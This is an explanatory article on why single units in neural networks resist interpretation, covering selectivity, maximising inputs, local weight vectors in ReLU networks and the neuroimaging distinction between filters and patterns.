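# Why individual neurons in standard neural networks are hard to interpret

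## What a unit is and what it would mean to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixel values of a photograph into scores for different kinds of object, or a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. It consists of many small computing elements in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of this computation by running the network on examples and adjusting its numerical coefficients, of which there may be billions, until the outputs are right. The trained network can work very well without anyone knowing what the elements in the middle represent, which is what the field of interpretability tries to find out.

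The obvious place to start is with the network's individual elements, called neurons after the brain cells that inspired them, or more neutrally, units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes them as the natural computational units of a network. According to the review, if they were also the basic pieces of the network's representations, each would match exactly one property of the input, but in practice many do not.

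### From a weighted sum to a point in space

A single unit does very little. It receives a list of numbers, x, multiplies each by a coefficient of its own, and adds up the products. The list of coefficients is the unit's weight vector, w. The unit then adds a constant, its bias b, and usually passes the total through a nonlinearity, which is a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A simple and common one is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. The whole computation fits on one line:

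output = ReLU(w·x + b) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The class notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) work through a toy layer with three inputs and three units. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second unit's sum is 1.57. The third unit has only negative weights, and its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero. The example has no bias. With these inputs, a bias of −0.5 would lower the first unit's output to 0.166, and a bias of −1 would lower it to zero.

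The unit divides the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary. It is off on one side and on on the other, where its output grows with distance from the boundary. The weights set the orientation of the boundary and the bias sets its height (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*).

A layer is a set of units that all read the same inputs. Their outputs are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. The toy layer's activation space is three-dimensional, and the input above gives the point (0.67, 1.57, 0.00). A direction is any line through activation space (or through the space of inputs), so the three unit axes are three directions among infinitely many. Another is the diagonal along which the first two outputs rise together, which no single unit's output measures.

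A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. Under this definition, a feature might be represented by a single unit or by a direction in the activations of many units.

What counts as one unit depends somewhat on the kind of network. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture and produces a map with one number per position. Feucht and Bau note that usage varies, and that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. The channel is the better candidate for interpretation because all its positions share the same weights and therefore respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

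Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token they keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which successive layers read and add to. The units are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) describes a unit as taking the residual stream at a given token, computing a weighted sum, and passing that sum through a nonlinearity to produce a single number. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the word "neuron" only for these values immediately after the nonlinearity (in their case GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU), not for the direct outputs of a linear step.

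### What a name would require

In the simplest sense, interpreting a unit means giving it a name, such as "the curve unit", "the German unit" or "the snow unit". The name's referent would be the one kind of input that the unit picks out. For such a name to work, the unit must be selective, meaning that it responds to its referent and to little else. It must also be readable, meaning that someone who sees only the unit's output can tell what the input contained.

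Many units are not selective. Black and colleagues show a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Neither "dog nose" nor any other short name describes such a unit well.

It is possible to put a number on selectivity. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, begin with the statistical association between a unit's activations and a concept. They find the fraction of all units whose association with that concept is at least as strong, and take the negative logarithm of this fraction. The result is large when few other units do as well. They then divide it by the sum of the same quantity over every concept on their list:

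selectivity(unit, concept) = surprisal(unit, concept) / Σ surprisal(unit, every concept on the list)

A score of 1 would mean that all of the unit's surprisal belongs to one concept. But the sum covers only the concepts on the list, and Knauer and Rodner warn that shorter lists tend to give higher scores. Less formal checks have the same limit, since "little else" means little else among the things somebody thought to look for.

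One might expect readability to follow from selectivity. It doesn't, and the reason is base rates. Imagine a unit that switches on for 99% of pictures of a rare bird and for only 1% of all other pictures. That looks like a bird unit. Now suppose the bird appears in one picture in a thousand. Out of 100,000 pictures, 100 show the bird and the unit switches on for 99 of them; it also switches on for 999 of the remaining 99,900. A reader who sees the unit on and says "bird" will be right about 9% of the time. In general,

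P(bird | on) = P(on | bird) × P(bird) / P(on)

and the middle factor has nothing to do with the unit. It comes from whatever collection of inputs the reader has in mind. Wilam makes the more general point that a reading of a unit is a distribution over some population of inputs, and that a researcher chose the population.

Differences in scale also make a unit's output hard to interpret. According to Wilam, one unit's output may usually be near 0 and another's near 3, and one may vary by tenths while another varies by tens, so a rise of 0.5 can be large for one unit and negligible for another. Without a record of a unit's usual outputs, a reader cannot tell whether a given output is high.

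By construction, a unit is closer to a thermometer than to a name. A reading of 38 degrees gives the temperature quite exactly, but a fever, a warm bath or a summer afternoon could have produced it. This isn't a defect in the thermometer, because measuring a quantity is a different job from naming its cause. A name such as "Grandmother" identifies a person without describing her height or temperature. Like the thermometer reading, a unit's output can have different causes. In the toy layer above, the input (0, 0, 0.66) would also have given the first unit an output of 0.67, although two of the three inputs have dropped to zero.

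A unit that measures a weighted sum can still indicate one specific kind of thing, depending on the inputs it receives. A smoke alarm measures particles in the air, but in most houses an alarm is usually a fair sign that something is burning. Similarly, training might arrange a unit's weights so that, among the inputs the network actually receives, only one kind of thing ever makes the sum high. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question.

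### From grandmother cells to hidden units

Neuroscientists asked this question about brains long before anyone asked it about software. According to Black and colleagues, the dominant view for roughly a century was the neuron doctrine, which holds that we can understand a nervous system by understanding how individual neurons respond and what roles they play in larger circuits. The doctrine had successes. In 1959 Jerry Lettvin and his colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches, such as flies, and in 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

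The best-known idea of how specific a neuron's response could be is the "grandmother cell", which *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces to a joke. Around 1969, Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a person's mother, seen from any angle, in person or in caricature. After the surgeon removes all of them from a patient, the patient remembers a red dress that walked around the house but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons, and had predicted separate regions of cortex for faces, places and emotional expressions.

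Gross classes these cells as an extreme case of labelled-line coding, in which activity in a given cell always stands for the same thing, and the cell's connections, not the rhythm of its firing, determine what that is. A unit in an artificial network is a natural place to look for a labelled line because its incoming connections are its weight vector, which anyone with the network's files can read. The alternative is ensemble coding, in which each cell responds somewhat differently, one to wrinkles, another to white hair, another to several old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies a particular grandmother.

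The biological evidence leans towards ensembles but doesn't rule out grandmother cells. In the early 1970s Gross's laboratory reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to faces and hands, and for some time these were the best evidence for grandmother cells. Most of them don't meet the strict definition, which requires a cell to respond to one face only, and to do so across changes of size, orientation and colour. Even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, for a variety of other faces.

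Recordings from human patients came closer to the strict standard. Feucht and Bau describe a cell from a 2005 study by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. They add that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the study's authors, has since come to doubt this line of work. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the discoverers of a similar cell for Jennifer Aniston reject the extreme version of the hypothesis, on which exactly one cell responds to each concept: that they could find such a cell at all suggests that there are others like it. A unit can therefore have a referent without being the only unit that has it. (Lettvin's surgeon, after all, had to remove thousands.)

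The case for interpreting ensembles of units in artificial networks came from the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units in the 1980s. The central text is Paul Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Smolensky proposed that the structure of a network's representation may be interpretable only along axes that do not line up with single units.

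Two years later, Smolensky (1988) set out the reasoning behind this kind of view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He argues that concepts are patterns of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. The most straightforward alternative, that each unit stands for a concept the way a word does, would in his view leave a network with too little computing power. Its only operation would be activation spreading between associated words, which might explain how quickly people name things but could not answer a question or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Since a network's operations are simple, he argues, the meanings have to be complicated. Such a pattern is now called a distributed representation, which Gurnee and colleagues define as a feature that lies along a direction other than a single unit's axis. The direction may involve as few as two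 to five units or as many as the whole layer.

Smolensky's claim is narrower than it may seem. His examples include a model that learned to turn English verbs into their past tense, in which "go" is represented by a large pattern over units that stand for things like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness." Those units do have referents, though much finer ones than words, which the modellers took from linguistics and assigned in advance. He had no general answer for what hidden units, whose values are determined by training, refer to, and he named the analysis of trained networks as one way to find one. His account is a hypothesis about how minds work, so it cannot establish what any particular trained unit responds to.

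In 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount, Dumitru Erhan searched for the inputs that most strongly activate individual units in a network trained on handwritten digits. He found lines and curves in particular positions for units in early layers, and entire digits for units in late layers. His search predates the studies by Andrej Karpathy and colleagues in 2016 and David Bau and colleagues in 2017, which Wilam describes as the first inspections of hidden units. Later inspections also found units like the one that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and researchers came to suspect that networks represent more features than they have units, a condition they call superposition.

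Most researchers now train a second model on the first and interpret that instead. The second model is either a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a named property from a layer's activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to reconstruct those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some work from 2026 studies the units themselves again. Wilam tries to turn the direct reading of units into a calibrated measurement, and Knauer and Rodner search for selective units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares the axes of language models with randomly rotated ones and finds that the original axes carry information of their own.

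## What one weighted sum reveals about an input, and what it leaves open

In Feucht and Bau's toy layer, the first unit produced almost the same output for two quite different inputs. Any unit with more than one input produces the same sum for infinitely many input vectors, and its weights determine which vectors share a sum.

### The part along w and the remainder

Given a weight vector w, any input x is the sum of a multiple of w and a remainder u at right angles to w:

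x = (w·x / |w|²) w + u, where w·u = 0

Here |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The remainder u is at right angles to w, so it contributes nothing to the weighted sum. Replacing u with any other vector at right angles to w, however long, doesn't change the unit's output. If the unit has d inputs, its sum fixes x in one dimension and leaves the other d − 1 free.

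A unit with weight vector w = (3, 4) gives the same weighted sum for the inputs (3, 4), (7, 1) and (−1, 7), because 9 + 16, 21 + 4 and −3 + 28 all equal 25. All three inputs have the same part along w, which is (3, 4) itself, and differ only in their remainders, which are (0, 0), (4, −3) and (−4, 3) respectively. Every other point on the line through them also gives 25. The inputs (7, 1) and (−1, 7) are at right angles to each other, so a unit with either of them as its weight vector would give zero for the other.

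A reader who knows w and sees the sum 25 can divide by |w| to find that x extends 5 units along w. The length of x must be at least 5, since a remainder can only add length. If the reader also knows that x has length exactly 5, there can be no remainder, so x must be (3, 4).

Among inputs of equal length, a weighted sum close to the largest possible value narrows down the input's direction much more than a middling one does. Two inputs that both reach 90% of the largest possible sum are at most about 52 degrees apart. At 50% they can be 120 degrees apart, and at 10% they can point in nearly opposite directions.

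How much of a typical input x lies along w depends on the data. The neutral case is isotropic data, which spread equally in all directions. If w lies along one of d perpendicular axes, the squared coordinates of x on those axes add up to |x|², and by symmetry each axis has the same average share, 1/d. In *No More DeLuLu*, Bouhsine (2026) trained units with 28 × 28 = 784 weights each, one per pixel, on pictures of handwritten digits. For isotropic data, the average share along any one of those weight vectors would be 1/784, or about 0.13%, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees between x and w.

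Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to have similar brightness, so pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The share along a trained weight vector can therefore be far above or below 0.13%. A small share can also be useful. Bouhsine's baseline classifier computes only ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels and gets 92% of the test digits right.

Other units can capture what the first unit's sum leaves out, because they have different weight vectors. A second unit with the weights (4, −3) produces sums of 0, 25 and −25 for (3, 4), (7, 1) and (−1, 7), which separates all three inputs. ReLU then turns the −25 into zero, so (3, 4) and (−1, 7) again produce the same pair of outputs. Adding a third unit with the weights (−4, 3) separates them. These extra units don't help someone interpret the first unit by itself.

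### The input that gives the largest sum

A high sum is more informative than a middling one, so one natural way to describe a unit is by the input that maximises its sum. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) identifies this input, for a first-layer unit, with the weight vector, up to scale, provided that inputs have bounded length. People who repeat the claim can easily drop this condition, but without it the sum has no maximum, because scaling up any input with a positive sum increases the sum.

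Without a limit on the inputs, no input maximises the weighted sum. The input w gives the sum |w|², and 2w gives twice as much. Scaling up any input with a positive sum increases the sum without limit, so the direction of w isn't special here. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) remark in *Don't trust your eyes* that on unbounded inputs the maximiser of such a unit is proportional to its weight vector, but strictly, that also requires a limit on the input's length.

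Now fix the length of the input at r. Write a for how far x extends along w, so that the sum is a|w|. Because the part along w and the remainder are at right angles, a² + |u|² = r². Any length that goes into the remainder is therefore missing from a, and the sum is largest when u is zero:

w·x ≤ r|w|, with equality only for x = r·w/|w|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the input of length r that maximises the weighted sum w·x points in the same direction as w. For w = (3, 4) and r = 10, that input is (6, 8), which gives 50. Penalising length instead of fixing it leads to the same direction. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) subtract λ|x|² from the quantity they maximise, where λ is a positive constant. For a plain weighted sum, the maximising input is then x = w/(2λ).

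Pixels obey a different limit. Each has a brightness between 0 and 1, so the possible pictures fill a box. If w has any negative coordinates, r·w/|w| lies outside this box and is not a possible picture at all. To find the maximising input inside the box, note that the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … has one term per pixel, and that each pixel can be set without regard to the others. The best choice is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. (Where the weight is exactly zero, the pixel makes no difference.)

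The maximising input is a corner of the box, and it shows only the signs of the weights. The first unit of the toy layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its maximising input is (1, 0, 1). The weight of −0.02 barely affects what the unit computes, yet it makes its pixel fully black, just as the weight of 1.01 makes its pixel fully white. Every two-input unit with positive weights, such as w = (3, 4), has the same maximising input, (1, 1).

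Knowing the minimising input and the two extreme outputs as well doesn't rescue the method. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a unit with more than one input, these four facts together can leave its behaviour elsewhere undetermined. The following two units, slightly adjusted from their proof to avoid ties, make the point:

f(x) = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

g(x) = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but for the input (1, 1), f gives 0.99 and g gives 0.01. The problem is somewhat worse than the proof suggests. The proof counts a unit as recoverable if its minimum is at (0, 0), but the weight vectors (3, 4) and (1, 6), without biases, both give a minimum of 0 there and a maximum of 7 at (1, 1).

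Erhan and colleagues tried the box limit when searching for inputs that maximise units in higher layers, and report that it gave worse results on handwritten digits. They don't say why, and those units are not plain weighted sums of pixels. They also doubted that the limit was needed, because they wanted something that looked like a weight vector rather than a possible picture.

Other limits give other answers. If the absolute values of the coordinates may add up to at most r, the best input puts everything on the single largest weight, so for (3, 4) it is (0, r). Even "length" depends on a choice of units. Suppose x₁ is a distance in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres instead. Its numerical values grow tenfold, its weight drops from 3 to 0.3, and the unit computes exactly what it did before. But under a length limit the maximising input is now proportional to (0.3, 4), which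 in the old units is (0.03, 4) rather than (3, 4). For pixels, which all share one scale, this is a minor worry. It is a real one for units whose inputs are the outputs of other units, since those differ in scale. (Letting the spread of the data set the limit removes the dependence on units, and moves the maximiser away from w again.)

So the maximising input is the weight vector, up to scale, under one kind of limit on the inputs, but not in general. A description of a unit by its maximising input therefore depends on which inputs are allowed as well as on the unit itself.

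### What the nonlinearity changes

Adding a bias to the sum w·x raises or lowers it by the same amount for every input, so the bias cannot change which input gives the largest sum. A strictly increasing nonlinearity cannot change this either, because a larger sum always gives a larger output. Erhan and colleagues maximise the sum before the nonlinearity, but with an increasing function such as the sigmoid, they would find the same input by maximising the output.

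ReLU increases only where the weighted sum is positive. If some allowed input makes the sum positive, the input that maximises the sum also maximises the unit's output. Otherwise, every allowed input gives an output of zero, so they all tie. For example, with w = (3, 4), inputs of length 5 and a bias of −30, the largest possible sum is 25 − 30 = −5, so the unit always outputs zero.

ReLU also discards information where it is flat. When the unit is on, a reader who knows w and b can calculate the projection w·x exactly from the output. When it is off, the reader learns only that w·x is at most −b, which places x somewhere in an unbounded half of the input space. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, dips slightly below zero for negative sums, then climbs back towards zero as the sums become more negative. Sums of about −0.3 and −1.4 both give an output of about −0.11, so a small negative output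 doesn't determine the projection.

### Units that take their inputs from other units

The weight vector of a first-layer unit in an image network has one number per pixel and colour, so anyone can display it as a picture. In later layers, a unit's weights multiply the outputs of other units, and a weight of 0.9 on unit 17 means little to someone who doesn't know what unit 17 responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which make sense only after someone works out what each variable stands for.

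In language models, the problem begins in the first layer, because its units take in lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Montavon and colleagues class such lists as something people cannot read directly, unlike pictures and text.

One might hope to get back to pixels by arithmetic: replace each earlier unit by its own weighted sum, and multiply out. In a ReLU network this works exactly, provided one keeps track of which units are on. For a given input x, ReLU in effect multiplies a unit's sum by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Collect these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), the mask. If W₁ contains the weight vectors of the first layer as its rows and b₁ contains the biases, then a second-layer unit with weights w and bias b has the sum

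w·D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b = v(x)·x + c(x)

with v(x) = W₁ᵀD(x)w and c(x) = w·D(x)b₁ + b. In words, v(x) takes the weight vectors of the first-layer units that are on, multiplies each by the hidden unit's coefficient for it, and adds them up. Each further layer brings another weight matrix and another mask into the product. *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) derives this product for networks without biases, and *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) gives the version with them.

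The vector v(x) has one coordinate per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. It acts as the hidden unit's weight vector, but only locally, for inputs with the same mask as x. Suppose the first layer has a unit A with weights (3, 4) and no bias, and a unit B with weights (1, −2) and a bias of −1. A hidden unit adds the output of A and subtracts twice the output of B, so its own weight vector is (1, −2). Depending on the input, it has four different local weight vectors:

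| Input x | First-layer units that are on | v(x) | c(x) | Hidden unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | A | (3, 4) | 0 | 25 |
| (7, 1) | A and B | (1, 8) | 2 | 17 |
| (5, −6) | B | (−2, 4) | 2 | −32 |
| (−5, −1) | neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The inputs (3, 4) and (7, 1), which gave the same output in unit A, now give different outputs. But near each input, the hidden unit is still a weighted sum, so small changes at right angles to its local weight vector don't affect its output.

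The local weight vector is also the gradient of the hidden unit's sum, meaning the sum's rate of change with respect to each pixel. This is why gradients can be used to explain single outputs. In a network without biases, c(x) disappears and the sum equals the gradient times the input. Montavon and colleagues and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) both use this property.

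Multiplying the weight matrices without the masks gives one vector for all inputs. In the example this vector is (1, 8), which is right only when A and B are both on. Voss and colleagues call such products "expanded weights" and find them useful in some cases. In InceptionV1, for instance, these weights help show that one unit responds to a lack of colour in the centre of its patch.

Expanded weights can also mislead badly. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture and equally to a change from fine to coarse. Fine texture in a given place excites such a unit in one case and inhibits it in the other, and in the expanded weights the two effects cancel, as if fine texture had no influence. A small unit with the same problem computes

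ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

The unit measures how different its two inputs are. Among input vectors of a fixed length, two maximise its output, and they point in opposite directions. Without the ReLUs, the two terms would add up to zero for every input.

Erhan and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2009 to a method that pictured a second-layer unit as a weighted mixture of first-layer weight vectors. Their networks used sigmoids, so the mask contains slopes instead of ones and zeros. They showed that the mixture roughly matches the gradient as long as the first-layer units do not saturate, meaning their sums avoid the ranges where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

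Nonlinearity also lets a second-layer unit respond only within a bounded region of the input space, which a first-layer unit cannot do. Suppose four first-layer units compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and a second-layer unit gives each of them the weight −1 and has a bias of 1. Its output is ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), which is positive only inside a small diamond around (0, 0) and reaches its maximum at (0, 0), even with no limit on the inputs. This region is much closer to what a name for the unit requires than half of the input space is. But nobody could infer the diamond from the unit's weight vector, (−1, −1, −1, −1), without knowing what the four first-layer units compute.

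The local weight vector v(x) is exact, but it depends on x. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the network's weights as the most natural place to look for a description that holds in every context, because each weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another wherever they occur. By contrast, v(x) is valid for only one mask. All inputs that share a mask form a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls a network highly interpretable within each such region, because there it reduces to a single linear map. That is fair for a single region, but 100 earlier units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ masks, or about 10³⁰, and although many of these never occur, the rest are too many to inspect one by one.

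The weights also don't show which masks matter. A network may have some regions that contain most of the photographs it will ever process and others that no photograph falls into. To learn what a hidden unit responds to in practice, a researcher has to supply inputs. They can search for an input that makes the output large, compute v(x) for a particular picture, or record the outputs over a collection of pictures whose contents are known.

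## Why the weight vector is not a picture of what the unit detects

In a picture of a first-layer unit's weights, the strongest parts are not necessarily what the unit detects. Weights both pick up the quantity that the unit extracts from its inputs and cancel variation that would otherwise disturb the sum. A large weight may serve either purpose, and the weight vector alone doesn't show which.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings, as probes are trained on network activations, and drew the weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut into the wrong part of the brain. It distinguishes the filter, which is the weight vector that best extracts a quantity from the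 data, from the pattern, which is the direction in which the data move when that quantity changes. The two usually differ because the filter must also cancel distractors, which are structured variation in the data that carries no information about the quantity. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction to the units of neural networks.

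### An input with a weight but no signal

Imagine two microphones in a room with a singer and a noisy fan. One microphone picks up both, and the other, behind the fan, picks up only the fan. Write y for the singer's sound and e for the fan's, and suppose that they vary independently. The two recordings are then

x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1)

so x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e. Haufe and Kindermans both use this example, though with a brain signal and a heartbeat, or no story at all, in place of the singer and the fan.

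A unit with the weight vector (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = y, which is exactly the singer's sound, and no other weight vector does this. The singer's pattern across the two microphones is (1, 0), because when y rises by one, x₁ rises by one and x₂ doesn't change. Anyone who took the weights for a picture of the signal would wrongly conclude that both microphones pick up the singer equally well, since the two weights have the same magnitude.

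Getting from the filter to the pattern takes one more ingredient, the covariance matrix S of the inputs. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. S contains the covariance of every pair of inputs, with each input's own variance on the diagonal. Since y and e are independent, the entries are

Var(x₁) = Var(y) + Var(e), Var(x₂) = Var(e), Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(e)

Multiplying S by the filter w = (1, −1) gives

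S·w = (Var(y) + Var(e) − Var(e), Var(e) − Var(e)) = (Var(y), 0)

The fan drops out of both coordinates, and what remains points along (1, 0).

Suppose now that the fan reaches the two microphones in different proportions, while the singer still reaches only the first. To cancel the fan, the filter has to stay at right angles to the distractor's direction, so it turns whenever the distractor does:

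| Distractor direction | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the distractor at (3, 1), the microphone that never picks up the singer has three times the weight of the one that does. The filter matches the pattern only when the distractor is at right angles to the signal.

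One filter can also correspond to quite different patterns. The weights (1, −1) extract y both from the recordings above and from x = y(0, −1) + e(1, 1), where only the second microphone picks up the singer, with the sign flipped. So nobody can tell from these weights which microphone the singer is near. As Haufe and colleagues put it, nonzero weights on both inputs show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

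Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weight vector. With two inputs this is strictly true, because only one direction is at right angles to the distractor. With many inputs and few distractors, more directions would work. The shortest weight vector that works is the signal's direction with everything it shares with the distractors removed, then rescaled.

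Real noise seldom cancels completely, but the weights can be just as misleading when it doesn't. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier distinguishes two conditions using inputs x₁ and x₂. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. The noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. By itself, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and x₂ has one of 0.04. The best linear classifier computes x₁ + 2x₂, which has a correlation of 0.92 because adding 2x₂ reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The uninformative input therefore gets twice the weight of the informative one, and because both weights have the same sign, it doesn't look like a correction for noise.

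### Computing the pattern

For one unit with the weighted sum s = w·x, the pattern is

a = S·w / Var(s) = Cov(x, s) / Var(s)

Each coordinate of the vector a is the slope of the straight line that best predicts one input from the unit's sum. It is the average change in that input when the sum rises by one.

Haufe and colleagues prove a general version for several units at once. Put their filters into the columns of a matrix W and their sums into a vector s. Then look for a matrix A such that x = A·s + noise, where the noise has no correlation with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes the noise and leaves Cov(x)·W = A·Cov(s), so

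A = Cov(x)·W·Cov(s)⁻¹

The columns of A are the patterns. (The formula assumes that no unit's sum is a weighted combination of the others, since Cov(s) would then have no inverse.)

A pattern describes what varies with the unit's sum in a particular dataset, which isn't the same as what the unit uses. The expression Cov(x, s) / Var(s) doesn't contain w, so the pattern can be computed from recordings of the inputs and the sum without looking at the weights. If a third microphone picked up only the singer and had a weight of zero, its coordinate in the pattern would be 1, as high as that of the first microphone, although the unit ignores it.

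Patterns also depend on which units we analyse together. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same point about linear models that predict stimuli from brain activity or brain activity from stimuli. In both, a variable's weight depends on the other variables in the model, unless it is unrelated to them. In the room with the fan, if we analyse the unit that extracts the singer together with a unit that outputs x₁, the general formula gives the singer unit the pattern (0, −1) instead of (1, 0). If y rises by one while x₁ stays the same, the fan's contribution must have dropped by one, and that drop shows up at the second microphone. Both patterns are correct, but (1, 0) describes how the inputs change on average with y when x₁ is free to vary, and (0, −1) describes how they change when x₁ is fixed.

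The filter and the pattern point the same way exactly when w is an eigenvector of S, meaning that S·w is a multiple of w. Two simple cases meet this condition. In one, all distractors are at right angles to the signal, so the filter can follow the signal's direction without picking them up. In the other, the signal is mixed only with isotropic noise. Kindermans and colleagues note that no choice of weights can cancel such noise, so the shortest filter that extracts the signal points in the signal's direction. Haufe and colleagues give a slightly different condition, that the individual inputs be uncorrelated, but this isn't enough if their variances differ. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 4 and the weights are (1, 1), the pattern points along (1, 4).

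### The pattern as a maximising input

The input that maximises a weighted sum points along the weight vector if the limit is on the input's length, but along the pattern if the spread of the data sets the limit. This is a derivation, not a result from Haufe and colleagues, who don't discuss maximising inputs.

Suppose that the inputs have an average of zero and that S has an inverse. Allow every input x with

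x·S⁻¹x ≤ r²

This limits how unusual an input may be, allowing long steps in directions where the data vary a lot but only short steps where they hardly vary. If the data are Gaussian (bell-shaped), all inputs on the boundary have the same probability density.

Let S^½ be the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is S, and write x = S^½z. The limit then becomes |z| ≤ r, an ordinary limit on length, and the sum w·x becomes (S^½w)·z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best z points along S^½w. Multiplying by S^½ once more gives

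x = r·S·w / √(w·S·w)

which is proportional to S·w, the direction of the pattern. Since w·S·w is the variance of the unit's sum, this input is the pattern a times r standard deviations of the sum. Changing the scale of one input changes S and w together, so the maximiser remains the same physical input.

In the microphone example, the new limit is y²/Var(y) + e²/Var(e) ≤ r². The unit's sum is y, so any fan sound e uses up part of r² without raising the sum. The best input therefore has e = 0, which is the singer alone.

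Under the length limit, the maximiser points along (1, −1), a mixture of y = 2 and e = −1. The fan still contributes nothing to the sum, but it makes the input shorter. The inputs (2, 0) and (1, −1) both produce a sum of 2, while their lengths are 2 and about 1.41. The maximiser therefore includes the distractor only because it cancels some of the signal's length.

### How far filters and patterns differ in brain data

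Haufe and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets with different random noise and trained three versions of a linear classifier on each. The classifiers' filters had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern, while the patterns computed from these filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights recurred across data sets, so they would have passed a test of statistical significance.

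The two better filters came from classifiers with regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Haufe and colleagues argue that even a penalty strong enough to set most weights to zero does not guarantee that only the inputs that matter keep nonzero weights. A filter can have few nonzero weights even when the signal it extracts is present in many channels, or many when the signal is present in only one.

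The same gap between patterns and filters appeared in recordings from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a person resting with closed eyes. Each of five patterns almost exactly matched the effect of a single source in the brain, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The best correlations for the filters were only 0.27 to 0.56. All five filters had their largest weights over the middle of the head, although three of the signals came from the back.

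Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that such examples use weak signals. They added an artificial signal of varying strength to some channels of real recordings from 38 electrodes inside a patient's brain. The classifiers gave misleadingly high weights to channels without the signal only when it was weak compared with the noise, and even then those channels seldom ranked among the top ten. A likely reason is that a strong signal separates the conditions without cancelling noise.

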